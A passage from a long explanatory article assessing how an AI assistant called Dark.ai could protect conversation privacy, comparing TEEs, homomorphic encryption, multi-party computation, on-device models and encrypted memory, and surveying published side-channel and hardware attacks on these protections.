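Knauth and colleagues worked out in 2018 how to tie attestation to ordinary encrypted web connections in this way, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026).

*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system in which both sides create new secret numbers for each session. Once both sides have deleted them, someone who kept the old ciphertext has no stored key to steal. The system also signs each message and gives it a nonce, so a server in the middle cannot alter or replay a message unnoticed.

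Other services use a longer-lived key. In *EigenAI* (2026), users encrypt requests to a single public key for the whole application. The system splits the matching private key into *n* shares, any *t* of which can rebuild it, and stores them on different servers. The servers release the shares only to a TEE that passes attestation. This lets another approved machine decrypt a request later, for example to check the original answer. But anyone who obtained *t* shares could read every message encrypted to that key, so splitting it would add little protection against Eternal if Eternal ran all the servers.

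### A founder's question, step by step

In this example, a founder wants to buy a competitor, the fictional Kestrel Foods, before Kestrel announces a funding round. She asks Dark.ai whether to offer cash or shares. The table assumes that Dark.ai uses ephemeral keys and a TEE that stores nothing, which Eternal has not confirmed.

| Step | Founder's phone | Eternal's ordinary servers | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
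| She types the question | Plaintext *x* | Nothing | Nothing from her |
| The phone checks the attestation | *x* and the accepted fingerprints | The signed statement and *B* | Secret *b* |
| They agree on a key | *x*, secret *a* and *K* | *A* and *B*, but not *K* | *b* and *K* |
| She presses send | *x*, *K* and ciphertext *c* | *c* | *c* and *K* |
| The model works on the question | *x* and *K* | *c* | Plaintext *x*, the growing answer *y*, and *K* |
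| The answer comes back | Plaintext *x* and *y*, and *K* | Ciphertext *r* | *x*, *y* and *K*, until it erases them |
| Afterwards | *x* and *y*, if the app saves them | Possibly *c* and *r*, with no key | Nothing |

The readable text exists only on her phone and in the TEE, which keeps it for as long as the model needs it. Once the TEE has erased the text, it has no information about Kestrel Foods. If she asks a follow-up question, her phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again, encrypted, along with the new question.

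Eternal would still learn some metadata, normally including which account connected, when, from what network address, and how much data passed in each direction. Meta hides part of this by sending Incognito Chat requests through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who is connecting but not the message, while Meta's gateway receives the encrypted message without the user's identity. The two companies would have to cooperate to match a person to a request.

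Jones (2025), in *Startups bet on encrypted AI to win over privacy-wary users*, describes much the same path for messages at NEAR AI, whose users still depend on Nvidia and Intel to have built their hardware properly. Dark.ai's users might also have to trust Eternal to keep the hardware physically secure. The makers of TEEs often have rented cloud computers in mind, where one company writes the software and another owns the building. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that whoever houses the hardware has to protect it from physical attack. If "our own infrastructure" means machines in Eternal's own racks, then Eternal, which promises it cannot read the conversations, is also guarding the chips that are supposed to prevent it from reading them.

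### Running the model on the user's own device

The simplest way to keep a question from a company is to run the model on the user's own device, so that the question is never sent. Knodel and colleagues call this approach fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, and it needs neither a TEE nor attestation. As with every method here, anyone who gets into the device can still read the conversation.

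Model size limits what a device can run. Apple runs a model with about three billion parameters on its devices and sends harder requests to its servers. A good computer can run a considerably larger model. *Maverick* (2026) tests Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, running locally. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take about 32 gigabytes of memory, which few laptops have free. Llama 4, a larger open-weight model from Meta, did not fit on either test machine.

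*Maverick* offers a compromise, in which a weak computer hands the heaviest multiplications to a server. In one mode, the computer only checks that the server calculated correctly. The first piece of the answer then arrived about twice as fast as when the same computer did all the work, and each further piece required about 13.8 megabytes of traffic. But this check does not hide the prompt from the server. A separate privacy mode is meant to do that, so the speedup shouldn't be credited to the privacy mode.

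For a founder with a powerful workstation, a local model may well be the best way to address Goyal's worry. She would get somewhat worse answers, but she could disconnect the machine from the internet and test the privacy claim herself. Dark.ai has to give noticeably better answers than the local model to be worth the additional trust it requires.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption comes closest to what most people would imagine from Goyal's description. The user's device encrypts the question and keeps the only key. The server computes on the ciphertext without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer that only the device can decrypt.

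This is possible because the ciphertext's structure lets the server combine the encrypted versions of *u* and *v* to get an encrypted version of *u* + *v*, or of *u* × *v*, without learning either number. Most of a language model's computation is addition and multiplication. The rest includes operations such as division and exponentials, which CKKS, the common scheme for this work, cannot perform directly. Engineers closely approximate these operations over a limited range with polynomials, which use only addition and multiplication. Each multiplication in a chain also uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further calculation, so the server must periodically refresh it through bootstrapping, which requires a lot of computation.

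*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running a model with eight billion parameters this way. A prompt of 128 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. An older method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then reported 94.5 seconds for a similar task on one H100, 25.3 seconds on eight, and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards.

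Rapid progress has made some of the standard objections out of date. In 2024, Knodel and colleagues cited an estimate of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model, and Green wrote in January 2025 that the best schemes really worked only for very tiny models. An eight-billion-parameter model is small by current standards but not tiny.

It is still a long way from a usable assistant. The timing by You and colleagues covers only reading a prompt of perhaps 100 English words. The model must then generate the answer one token at a time, and each token requires more encrypted calculation. Eternal says it uses "frontier" models, which are generally far larger than the one timed, and a founder might want to attach a 40-page term sheet.

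Fan and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn what users write but follows the procedure, so their security argument doesn't cover a server that deliberately returns a wrong result. The length of the prompt also remains visible. Even so, with this method, Eternal's claim that it cannot read conversations would depend on mathematics and the user's own device rather than on a chip in a data centre.

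### Splitting the work between parties

Secure multi-party computation splits the question among two or more computers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose the number 42 represents part of a word. The phone can send 17 to one server and 25 to another. If it picks the first number at random from a large fixed range, and totals wrap around at the end of the range as on a clock, neither number alone reveals anything about the original.

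Addition is easy because each server can add its own shares. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires the servers to exchange messages, and a language model performs a vast number of multiplications. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model run this way, and an overhead of under 7% for running a model in a TEE.

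*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) extrapolates from published results to a model with 70 billion parameters and estimates that private methods of this kind would cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much as ordinary inference. They would also move 18 to 58 gigabytes of data per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take at least five days. A connection 100 times as fast would cut the transfer to 14 to 46 seconds per token, which is still too slow for a chat. One variant reduces the delay by preparing material in advance, but it needs about 1.4 terabytes of that material.

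The parties must also keep their shares separate. If Eternal owned both servers, users would have no protection from Eternal, so the company would need an independent partner to run the other half of the calculation.

### Hiding the person but not the question

A service can also hide who is asking while leaving the question readable. A relay like Meta's would do this if the message were not encrypted to a TEE. Apple's link to ChatGPT gives a version of this protection to users who don't log in to an OpenAI account. OpenAI can read their questions, but the terms forbid it from keeping them or training on them.

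This method costs little to run and works with any model, including the strongest closed ones. It may be enough for a question about a rash or a tax form. It protects the founder much less, because anyone who reads that somebody plans to buy Kestrel Foods before its funding round has learned the valuable part and can probably guess the rest.

| Method | Who can read the question on the way | Reported performance |
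|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's device | Nobody outside the device | Qwen3-32B ran locally in *Maverick*; Llama 4 did not fit |
| TEE | Nobody outside the TEE, if its hardware and software work as intended | Under 7% overhead |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody without the user's key | At best 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model |
| Multi-party computation | The computing parties, if they pool their shares | About five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model |
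| Relay alone | The company running the model | Close to an ordinary service, since the model itself runs normally |

### What leaves when the assistant uses tools

These measures protect a conversation between a user and a model. Web search, file tools and connected apps pass text to outside companies in ordinary assistants, and they can also send plaintext out of a TEE.

Knodel and colleagues write that TEEs generally cannot make internet requests, because the isolation that keeps others out also restricts what the program can reach. A company that wants web search has to deliberately add a connection to the outside. If the founder asks who owns Kestrel Foods, the model might search for "Kestrel Foods shareholders" and then for "tax on share-swap acquisitions India". The search company has to read both queries to answer them, and together they reveal most of her plan.

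The design of the opening determines who else can read the queries. The TEE could make its own encrypted connection to the search company, so that Eternal's ordinary servers carried only ciphertext. A simpler design would send the queries through an Eternal server outside the TEE, where Eternal could read every one. Even with the encrypted connection, Eternal would probably be the search company's customer. The search company might then keep records under Eternal's account, and Eternal could perhaps obtain them.

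Meta says that searches in Incognito Chat are not linked to the user's identity, and it lets users turn search off. Unlinked searches are harder to use for profiling, but the founder's search terms would still name the company she wants to buy.

The phone can encrypt an uploaded file, such as a contract, for the TEE just as it encrypts a message. But the software that extracts text from a PDF or recognises words in a scan must also run inside the TEE, because running it on an ordinary server would expose the whole document. Incognito Chat avoids this problem for now by accepting only text.

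The company that runs a connected email account or online drive usually already has readable copies of what the user keeps there. The assistant's requests also give it a record of which documents interested the user and when. If the assistant saves its advice about the acquisition to the drive, the company may be able to read that too.

Illia Polosukhin, a co-founder of NEAR AI, told Jones that some people are uncomfortable connecting their email or giving an AI direct access to their computer, and he thinks the lack of privacy limits how much people use AI. A TEE can reassure them about the company running the model, but it has no control over the services the AI connects to, such as email.

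Apple's system shows how protection can vary within one product. Simple requests stay on the device, and harder ones go to Apple's protected servers. Some go to ChatGPT if the user has enabled it, and ChatGPT receives them in plaintext. By default, Apple asks permission each time, which gives users a chance to notice. If they have logged in to an OpenAI account, OpenAI's privacy terms and their account settings apply to the request.

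Eternal could ask permission in the same way and show the exact search terms before sending them. It has not said whether Dark.ai will search the web or connect to other services. Leaving out search would make the assistant considerably less useful to researchers, whom Eternal wants as customers.

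## Where the protection can fail and how outsiders can check it

Eternal could build everything described so far and still expose the founder's question about Kestrel Foods. The question passes through her phone, the app, the network and the server's processor before it reaches the software inside the TEE, and it can leak at any of these points. Many of the attacks below need the help of whoever runs the servers, so users of an honest company may never face them. But Goyal has promised that Eternal *cannot* read conversations, and the fair test of that promise is whether the company could read them if it tried.

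### The phone and the app

Someone who controls the phone can see what the founder sees. Spyware can copy the screen, and a thief with the passcode can open any chats the app has saved. Nothing Eternal does on its servers can prevent this. Keeping the phone updated, using a strong passcode and not saving chats all reduce the risk.

A local model can also leak its answers. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes reconstructing them from activity in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. An eavesdropper would normally need to run software on the same machine. The tests covered general chats, medical advice and code. The bar for success was fairly low, because an AI judge counted a reconstruction as a leak if it captured the topic or key points, even if it was partial or noisy. But the topic alone could reveal most of what someone planning a secret acquisition wants to hide.

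The app deserves more attention than the phone, because Eternal supplies it. The app encrypts the question, checks the attestation and holds the session key. A small change to the app could make it send Eternal a copy of every question, even if the TEE still worked correctly.

A web page is riskier than an installed app because the browser fetches the page's code from the company's server. The company could briefly send one user a doctored version, and she would probably never find out. An app store normally gives everyone the same signed package, which researchers can inspect later. CyberInsider reports that ExpressAI, a private assistant from the VPN company ExpressVPN, runs in the browser. Dark.ai's teaser showed a web address, which suggests a web version. Eternal could reduce the risk by publishing its app and page code, along with fingerprints of the code for an independent browser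 extension to check.

### What the size and timing of messages reveal

Assistants usually show an answer a few words at a time, and each piece crosses the network in its own encrypted packet. Ordinary web encryption hides the words but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + constant.

Anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi, can record the sizes of the packets and the time between them.

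In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much these patterns reveal. The two Microsoft researchers chose a sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and trained software to identify the money-laundering chats from the encrypted traffic alone. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training to test the software on wording it had not been trained on.

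The score combines precision (the share of flagged chats that are on the topic) with recall (the share of on-topic chats that get flagged). The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's models, at 82% to 84%, and lower still for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%.

McDonald and Bar Or then projected what would happen if one money-laundering chat were hidden among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they estimated that the software could catch 5% to 20% of the target chats without any false alarms. I would not rely too heavily on this estimate, and they also urge caution. At 5% recall, one false alarm per 10,000 innocent chats would cut precision from 100% to about 5%, and the experiment had only 11,716 innocent questions per model.

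They also tried three fixes. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, which benefited unusually little from batching.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random-length filler to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger chunks |
| Mix in decoy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

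Even small improvements like these can matter a great deal when the target is rare. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o scored 90.1% without any of these fixes, which meant about 90 false alarms for every correct one in the one-in-10,000 scenario. So Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) may well be right that the filler Microsoft now adds on its Azure cloud brings the risk below a practical level, although the company is judging its own product. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied.

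Later papers disagree about how much danger remains. *NetEcho* (2025) reports recovering both questions and answers with an average success rate of 95%, and finds the defences in seven common types of deployment ineffective. *SkillWatermark* (2026) says such reconstruction still works in specialised fields such as medicine and law, but that filler and batching have defeated an older method that rebuilt sentences from word lengths. It also says that classifiers like Microsoft's depend heavily on whether the user's prompt resembles something in their training data.

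In a newer test, published in September 2026 as *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 chats with ten open-weight models and sorted them into six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code. Their software picked the right kind 76.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. However, the chats came from only 60 different prompts, and the software was given the six possible answers in advance. An eavesdropper using this method might learn that the founder asked for an explanation, which would reveal far less than learning about Kestrel Foods.

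A TEE does not prevent traffic analysis, because observers can still see the size and timing of its encrypted answers. Eternal's ordinary servers would carry every answer, so Eternal could observe this pattern better than any internet provider. Microsoft recommends a VPN, which hides the pattern from the local network but not from the company running the service. Sending each answer all at once would remove most of the pattern, and padding it to one of a few standard lengths would hide much of what remained. The founder would have to wait longer to see the first word, but that seems a reasonable trade for a question about an acquisition. Eternal could offer this protection as a setting.

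### Recorded conversations and the December warning

An eavesdropper can also store the encrypted conversation and hope to decrypt it years later. This became a more pressing concern on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

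They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency. Post-quantum methods use different mathematics, chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these methods in the first half of 2027. They had previously expected the move to take several years. The US National Security Agency, however, called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Lupa.cz's *Našli jsme slabiny v šifrování, které chrání internet* reports that the agency also says attackers are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

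In the key agreement described earlier, the phone and the TEE can delete their secret numbers, which leaves no key to steal, but the public numbers *A* and *B* have already crossed the network. If a mathematical advance made it possible to calculate the secret *a* from a full-sized *A*, anyone who had kept *A*, *B* and the ciphertext could compute the key and read the conversation.

It is not public whether the December weaknesses affect this kind of key agreement. But Eternal wouldn't need to know in order to protect its users. A hybrid design runs an old method and a post-quantum one side by side and mixes the two results,

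*K* = H(*K*₁, *K*₂),

where H is a one-way function. An attacker then has to break both methods to get *K*. This also covers the possibility that the newer method turns out to be the weak one. The joint statement mentions recent Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography, the family to which NIST's main post-quantum standards belong, and says the December weaknesses have nothing to do with them. Lupa.cz describes that earlier work as concerning possible problems in some post-quantum methods.

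Replacing the key agreement is more urgent than replacing the attestation signatures. Someone who learns to forge those signatures in 2035 could deceive users from then on, but could not use the forgeries to decrypt a conversation recorded in 2026.

How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. The founder's question loses most of its value once she buys Kestrel Foods or gives up. A government's negotiating position or a journalist's source may stay sensitive for decades, and Eternal wants governments as customers. Eternal has not said which key agreement Dark.ai will use, but it would have little excuse for launching without a hybrid design, because a service that has not launched can start with one and avoid a migration.

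### Attacks on the memory of a TEE

Once the question reaches the server, its safety depends on the hardware. In 2025, researchers showed that people with access to the machine could cheaply defeat the leading server TEEs.

A server's processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. On current servers, the same data written to the same place produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who can watch the connection between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and, with enough repetitions, work out a secret. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this predictability as a major cause of two of the 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM.

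In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device that sits between the memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They built it for under $1,000 from second-hand parts that a hobbyist could assemble, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They tested it on recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory.

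On a fully updated Intel machine with trusted status, the researchers extracted a key used to vouch for the hardware's attestations. This was worse than reading one conversation, because the key let them sign false attestations for any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from one machine as coming from another. They ended up with a language model service that passed every check while running without TEE protection. On AMD's chips, they extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a new feature meant to hide its ciphertext from the host.

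Even after this work, Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, according to its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). The same notice covers Battering RAM and another attack, WireTap, which both affected an older generation of Intel servers. AMD also considers such attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues.

This position is defensible for a chipmaker, which assumes that a data centre guards its own machines, but it means a quick fix is unlikely. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory. An older version of its technology for personal computers varied the ciphertext on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

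Graphics processors have a related gap. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the hardware in Nvidia's confidential GPUs controls who may read the GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. The memory sits inside the GPU's package, so tapping it should be much harder than slipping a device under a removable module.

### Why it matters who owns the machines

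If Eternal rented its servers from a large cloud company, Eternal's staff would control the software but could not open the machines. The cloud company's technicians could, but they would have little reason to care about Dark.ai. For a physical attack to happen, the two companies would have to conspire, or someone inside the cloud company would have to be very determined.

If Eternal instead keeps the machines in its own building, as its plans may imply, it would control both the software and the hardware. It could privately extract the key from a single server, as Chuang and colleagues did, without tampering with the servers that answer customers. It could then run Dark.ai on ordinary, unprotected computers that send forged attestations. The founder's phone would check the signature and the fingerprint, find both correct, and send her question about Kestrel Foods to a machine Eternal could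 read.

I don't think a listed company is likely to do this, because it would take deliberate fraud and several employees would probably know. But a $1,000 device would make it possible, so the assurance is that Eternal would have to commit fraud to read users' conversations, not that it cannot read them. That is still much better than a privacy policy, but weaker than what Goyal wrote.

Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies that some blockchain services are adopting: verifying that the hardware sits in a secure cloud facility, and accepting only specific chips known to be in safe places. Both would help Dark.ai's users only if someone other than Eternal vouched for the location. Eternal could put its servers in an independent company's data centre, in locked cages that Eternal's staff can enter only under supervision, and have that company publish the list of chips. The app would then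 refuse any machine not on the list.

### Attacks that need no access to the machine

Physical attacks have received most of the publicity, but two 2026 studies show that an operator can sometimes manage with software alone.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with AMD's current type of TEE. They started from a flaw in the firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages a chip. AMD had acknowledged the flaw in 2021 without giving technical details. With administrator control of the server, they loaded an old version of the firmware, ran their own code on the security processor and extracted the secret from which it derives its attestation keys. They could then forge an attestation showing any firmware version, including a fully patched one.

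AMD received a report on the first part of the attack in January 2026 and on the second in April, and it issued a security brief on the first in May. To protect users, their app can refuse to connect to a Milan chip, whatever version the attestation lists. Eternal has not said what hardware it uses.

The attack in the other study recovers the user's question without breaking the attestation. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer converts the text into numbers by looking up each word fragment in a large table. The TEE hides the contents of the table's memory, but some signs of which parts the program reads remain visible. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues built a tool, described in *TDXRay* (2026), that lets a server's operator track those reads on Intel's TEE and match them to the words. According to the paper's abstract, a single recording is enough to recover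 a prompt reliably. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the recovered and original prompts across families of models.

*TDXRay* reports that all three Intel server processors tested were vulnerable. A protected GPU doesn't help, because the leak happens on the main processor before the model starts running. Intel's security model doesn't cover this class of attack. In a notice also titled *TDXRay*, AMD says the paper reports no new vulnerability in AMD products and that it considers the techniques known and out of scope.

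I find this the most worrying result for a service like Dark.ai, because the operator can carry out the attack without soldering hardware or forging a signature, and the customer's app detects nothing wrong. It is also the easiest of the hardware leaks to fix in software. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same whatever the user types, and tested it with the full 128,000-entry vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2 model. They found the slowdown acceptable, since running the model still takes most of the time. They told Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI about the attack in November 2025. Anyone assessing Dark.ai should ask whether its tokenizer works this way.

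### Mistakes in the software inside

Even a perfect TEE will run a program that has a bug in it. The most common danger is probably a crash report or debugging log that copies part of a conversation to an ordinary server. An attacker who found such a leak could get the full text of that part, without having to guess anything from timings.

Meta's experience suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. Christakis and Swire recount that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them severe, in Meta's protected system for WhatsApp before it launched. One let the software that manages the server give the TEE false information about the hardware and so read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight severe problems before release. It needed outsiders to find them even though it has far more security engineers than Eternal is likely to assign to Dark.ai.

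Such mistakes are easier to find in a smaller program. Each feature Dark.ai adds, such as reading PDFs or searching the web, brings more code into the TEE and more chances for text to leak.

### What turns a promise into something checkable

Outsiders cannot inspect Eternal's servers directly, so they need a chain of evidence that runs from code they can read to the machine that answers the phone:

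1. Eternal publishes the source code of the app and of everything that handles plaintext inside the TEE.
2. It makes the builds reproducible. Anyone who compiles the published code then gets exactly the same program, bit for bit, and therefore the same fingerprint. Without this, Eternal could publish clean code and run something else.
3. It records the fingerprint of every version in a public log that allows additions but no deletions or changes.
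4. The app checks the attestation itself and refuses any version missing from the log.
5. Independent specialists examine the code and publish what they find.

The log makes secret versions much harder to use, though it doesn't show that a version is safe. If Eternal built a version to spy on one customer, it would have to enter that version in the log, where researchers could see it and ask what it was for. This works only if everyone sees the same log, so outside organisations should keep copies and compare them.

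Publishing code achieves little without the other measures. An audit alone isn't enough either, because it covers only the software that existed during the few weeks of the audit. AI companies change their software constantly, so the version the founder uses in June may differ a good deal from the one the auditors read in February. Reproducible builds and a log would let her, or more realistically a researcher acting for everyone, see exactly what had changed since the audit.

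The chain still depends on the hardware's attestation being accurate. An operator with a stolen attestation key could copy a fingerprint from the log and attach it to any machine. Outsiders should therefore also check where the servers are.

### What rival assistants have published

Of the systems compared here, Meta's has the most complete public record. Before sending anything, a user's device checks that the TEE is running a version that Meta has entered in a public log. Besides the Trail of Bits review, the security firm NCC Group spent 115 person-days reviewing WhatsApp's message-summary feature. It read the source code and confirmed that the service keeps nothing after a request.

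These audits are good evidence about the shared foundations of Incognito Chat but weaker evidence about the chat product itself, because NCC Group looked at summarization, and a chat with web search does considerably more. Christakis and Swire say they have not assessed the quality of Meta's TEE, and they cite TEE.fail as a reason for caution.

ExpressAI is probably the closest match to Dark.ai among these products. It runs several open-weight models, including OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, in secure enclaves (TEEs) and stores chat histories with zero-access encryption. The security firm Cure53 tested its web interface, servers, encryption and key handling in February and March 2026. According to CyberInsider, Cure53 found that the design matched ExpressVPN's privacy goals, and the company dealt with the vulnerabilities before launch. A relatively small company can therefore have such a product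 audited before releasing it.

In the table, "not checked" is not a finding that the company has published nothing.

| Service | How it keeps the operator out | Attestation and public log | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Incognito Chat | TEE on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, with an outside relay | The device checks attestation against a public log | Trail of Bits and NCC Group |
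| ExpressAI | TEE, with zero-access storage | Not checked | Cure53 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | TEE | Hardware attests the code; log not checked | Not checked |
| Venice | Sells TEE-based services | Not checked | Not checked |
| Confer | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Proton's Lumo | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Dark.ai | Promises end-to-end encryption but has not explained the mechanism | None announced | None published |

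Outlook Business lists other things an assessment of Dark.ai should cover, including how users log in and recover a lost key. Key recovery deserves particular care because if Eternal can restore access for a customer who has lost both her phone and her password, it may be able to give itself the same access.

Dark.ai may also face a rival in India called Littl, which is being built by Aprameya Radhakrishna, the founder of the taxi service TaxiForSure and the social network Koo. Business Today counts Littl among the privacy-first assistants but gives no technical details, so Littl cannot yet be compared with the others.

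## The encrypted memory

According to Mathur, Eternal says Dark.ai's memory will be encrypted, users will control it, and it will carry context between sessions without giving the company access to that context. The promise of user control is the vaguest of these, since it could mean that users hold the only key or just that they can delete the memory.

Goyal wanted an AI he could talk to "without leaving a trace", but a memory deliberately keeps a record of what the user has said. In the Kestrel Foods example, the TEE could erase the founder's question as soon as it had answered. A memory has to last for months, be searchable by the assistant, and be available on her new phone when she replaces the old one. Each of these requirements puts more of her data, or the key to it, outside her device.

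Meta avoided the problem by giving Incognito Chat no memory. Christakis and Swire describe this as a trade-off between confidentiality and continuity, and worry about persistent memory because it turns separate conversations into a long-term profile. They leave open whether a provider can offer both. Two research designs and one small company's service from 2026 suggest that it can, with some new risks.

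### How the assistant stores a fact and finds it again

Suppose the founder mentions in March that she can spend at most Rs 40 crore in cash on Kestrel Foods. In June she asks for a note to her board about financing. A typical memory system would work like this:

1. After the March chat, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes a short statement, such as "Cash limit for Kestrel Foods: Rs 40 crore".
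2. A smaller model converts the statement into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system encrypts the statement and the embedding with the founder's key and saves them.
4. In June, the system makes an embedding of her new request and looks for stored embeddings close to it.
5. It decrypts the best matches and adds them to the model's input along with her request.
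6. The model writes a note that respects the Rs 40 crore limit, although she didn't mention it in June.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. It "remembers" only because the system gives it the old text again.

A common measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v*:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

If each embedding had only two numbers, her request might be (0.8, 0.6), the cash limit (0.6, 0.8) and a cake recipe (−0.6, 0.8). The request scores 0.96 against the cash limit and 0 against the recipe, so the system retrieves the cash limit.

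Searching by meaning alone is often not enough, because a question about what Alice said last Monday depends on a name and a date. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) describes a private memory system that first narrows the search by person, date, project and type of source. On a year of synthetic emails, messages and documents, this raised accuracy by 13 percentage points over searching by meaning alone. With Google's models, the system found material containing the right answer for 60.5% of questions, and it did worse with open-weight models. Dark.ai's memory will probably miss things too.

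### Searching on the device or inside a TEE

The simplest private design keeps the memories and the search on the user's phone. The phone finds the relevant statements and sends only those to the TEE with the question. Eternal could store an encrypted backup without handling the key.

Tinfoil, one of the companies already selling TEE-based AI, began with a similar design for saved chats. In *Towards Search, Memory, and More*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) explains why the company abandoned that design. Two devices could change the same chat at once, and the server could not merge the versions because it had only ciphertext. Browsers also have too little storage for a large search index. Tinfoil now sends the user's key to a TEE, which decrypts the chats, builds the index, encrypts everything again and discards the key. In June 2026, the company was still planning to add memory to this system.

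| | Search on the device | Search inside a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| What the TEE receives | The question and the memories that match it | The question, the key and any stored data it needs |
| What the company's storage can reveal | Size and timing of backups | Also which records the TEE fetches, unless the design hides this |
| Speed | Depends on the phone and the size of the memory | 2.32 seconds per question in *Opal*, including the answer |
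| New devices | Each needs the key and a copy of the index | Each needs only the key |
| Simultaneous changes | Devices have to resolve conflicts themselves | The TEE can merge them |

Servan-Schreiber argues that the privacy guarantee hasn't changed, because a TEE was already reading every prompt. This is true only while the TEE is secure. Under the first design, someone who broke into the TEE for one afternoon in December would get that afternoon's questions and the memories sent with them. Under the second, they could take the key and decrypt everything the founder had saved since January if they also had the stored files, which Eternal would have. Searching on the device is therefore safer for someone who doubts the hardware.

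Searching in a TEE also leaks information in a subtler way, because the server's operator can see which records the TEE fetches. The memories are usually too large to keep in the TEE, so it fetches encrypted records from an ordinary disk. According to Kaviani and colleagues, which records it fetches can reveal nearly as much as the question itself, because those records resemble the question in meaning. If the operator couldn't read any of the records, they would first have to learn what some of them were about, perhaps from when the user saved them.

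*Opal* hides the pattern with a technique called oblivious RAM. For each search, the TEE reads and rewrites a fixed number of encrypted blocks and keeps moving them around, so the operator can't tell which ones the search needed. With about 524,000 entries, a search moved 1.71 megabytes. Loading the whole store each time would also hide the pattern, but would move about 4.5 gigabytes.

The same system without the protection took 1.48 seconds per question, so the protection added less than a second. Kaviani and colleagues estimate that serving a million users would cost $5.21 million a year, including the AI models. This assumes that each user asks about 1,300 questions a year, or between three and four a day, and Goyal's power users would surely ask more.

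*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) reports less than 20% overhead for a similar system on 10,000 documents and 50,000 emails. Two of the four authors work for Supermem, an AI memory company. Their system obscures which records it fetches, but they leave oblivious RAM for future work.

Neither design fixes the hardware weaknesses described earlier. For example, retrieved memories become part of the prompt, so the tokenizer leak found in Intel's TEE would expose them too.

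### Turning embeddings back into text

A company would make a serious mistake if it encrypted the text of a memory but left the embedding readable for faster searching, even though an embedding looks like meaningless numbers.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. The model generates a candidate text, compares its embedding with the target, and revises the text repeatedly to bring the two closer. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, and also recovered full names from clinical notes. Longer passages are harder to recover, but 32 tokens is about 25 words, and a memory like the founder's cash limit is shorter than that.

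The attack needed access to the embedding model that produced the numbers, but keeping that model secret may not be enough to protect the data. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any matching pairs of examples, and then infer sensitive details of the original documents. The results are generally rougher than exact recovery, but the words "acquisition" and "Kestrel" alone would be enough to harm the founder.

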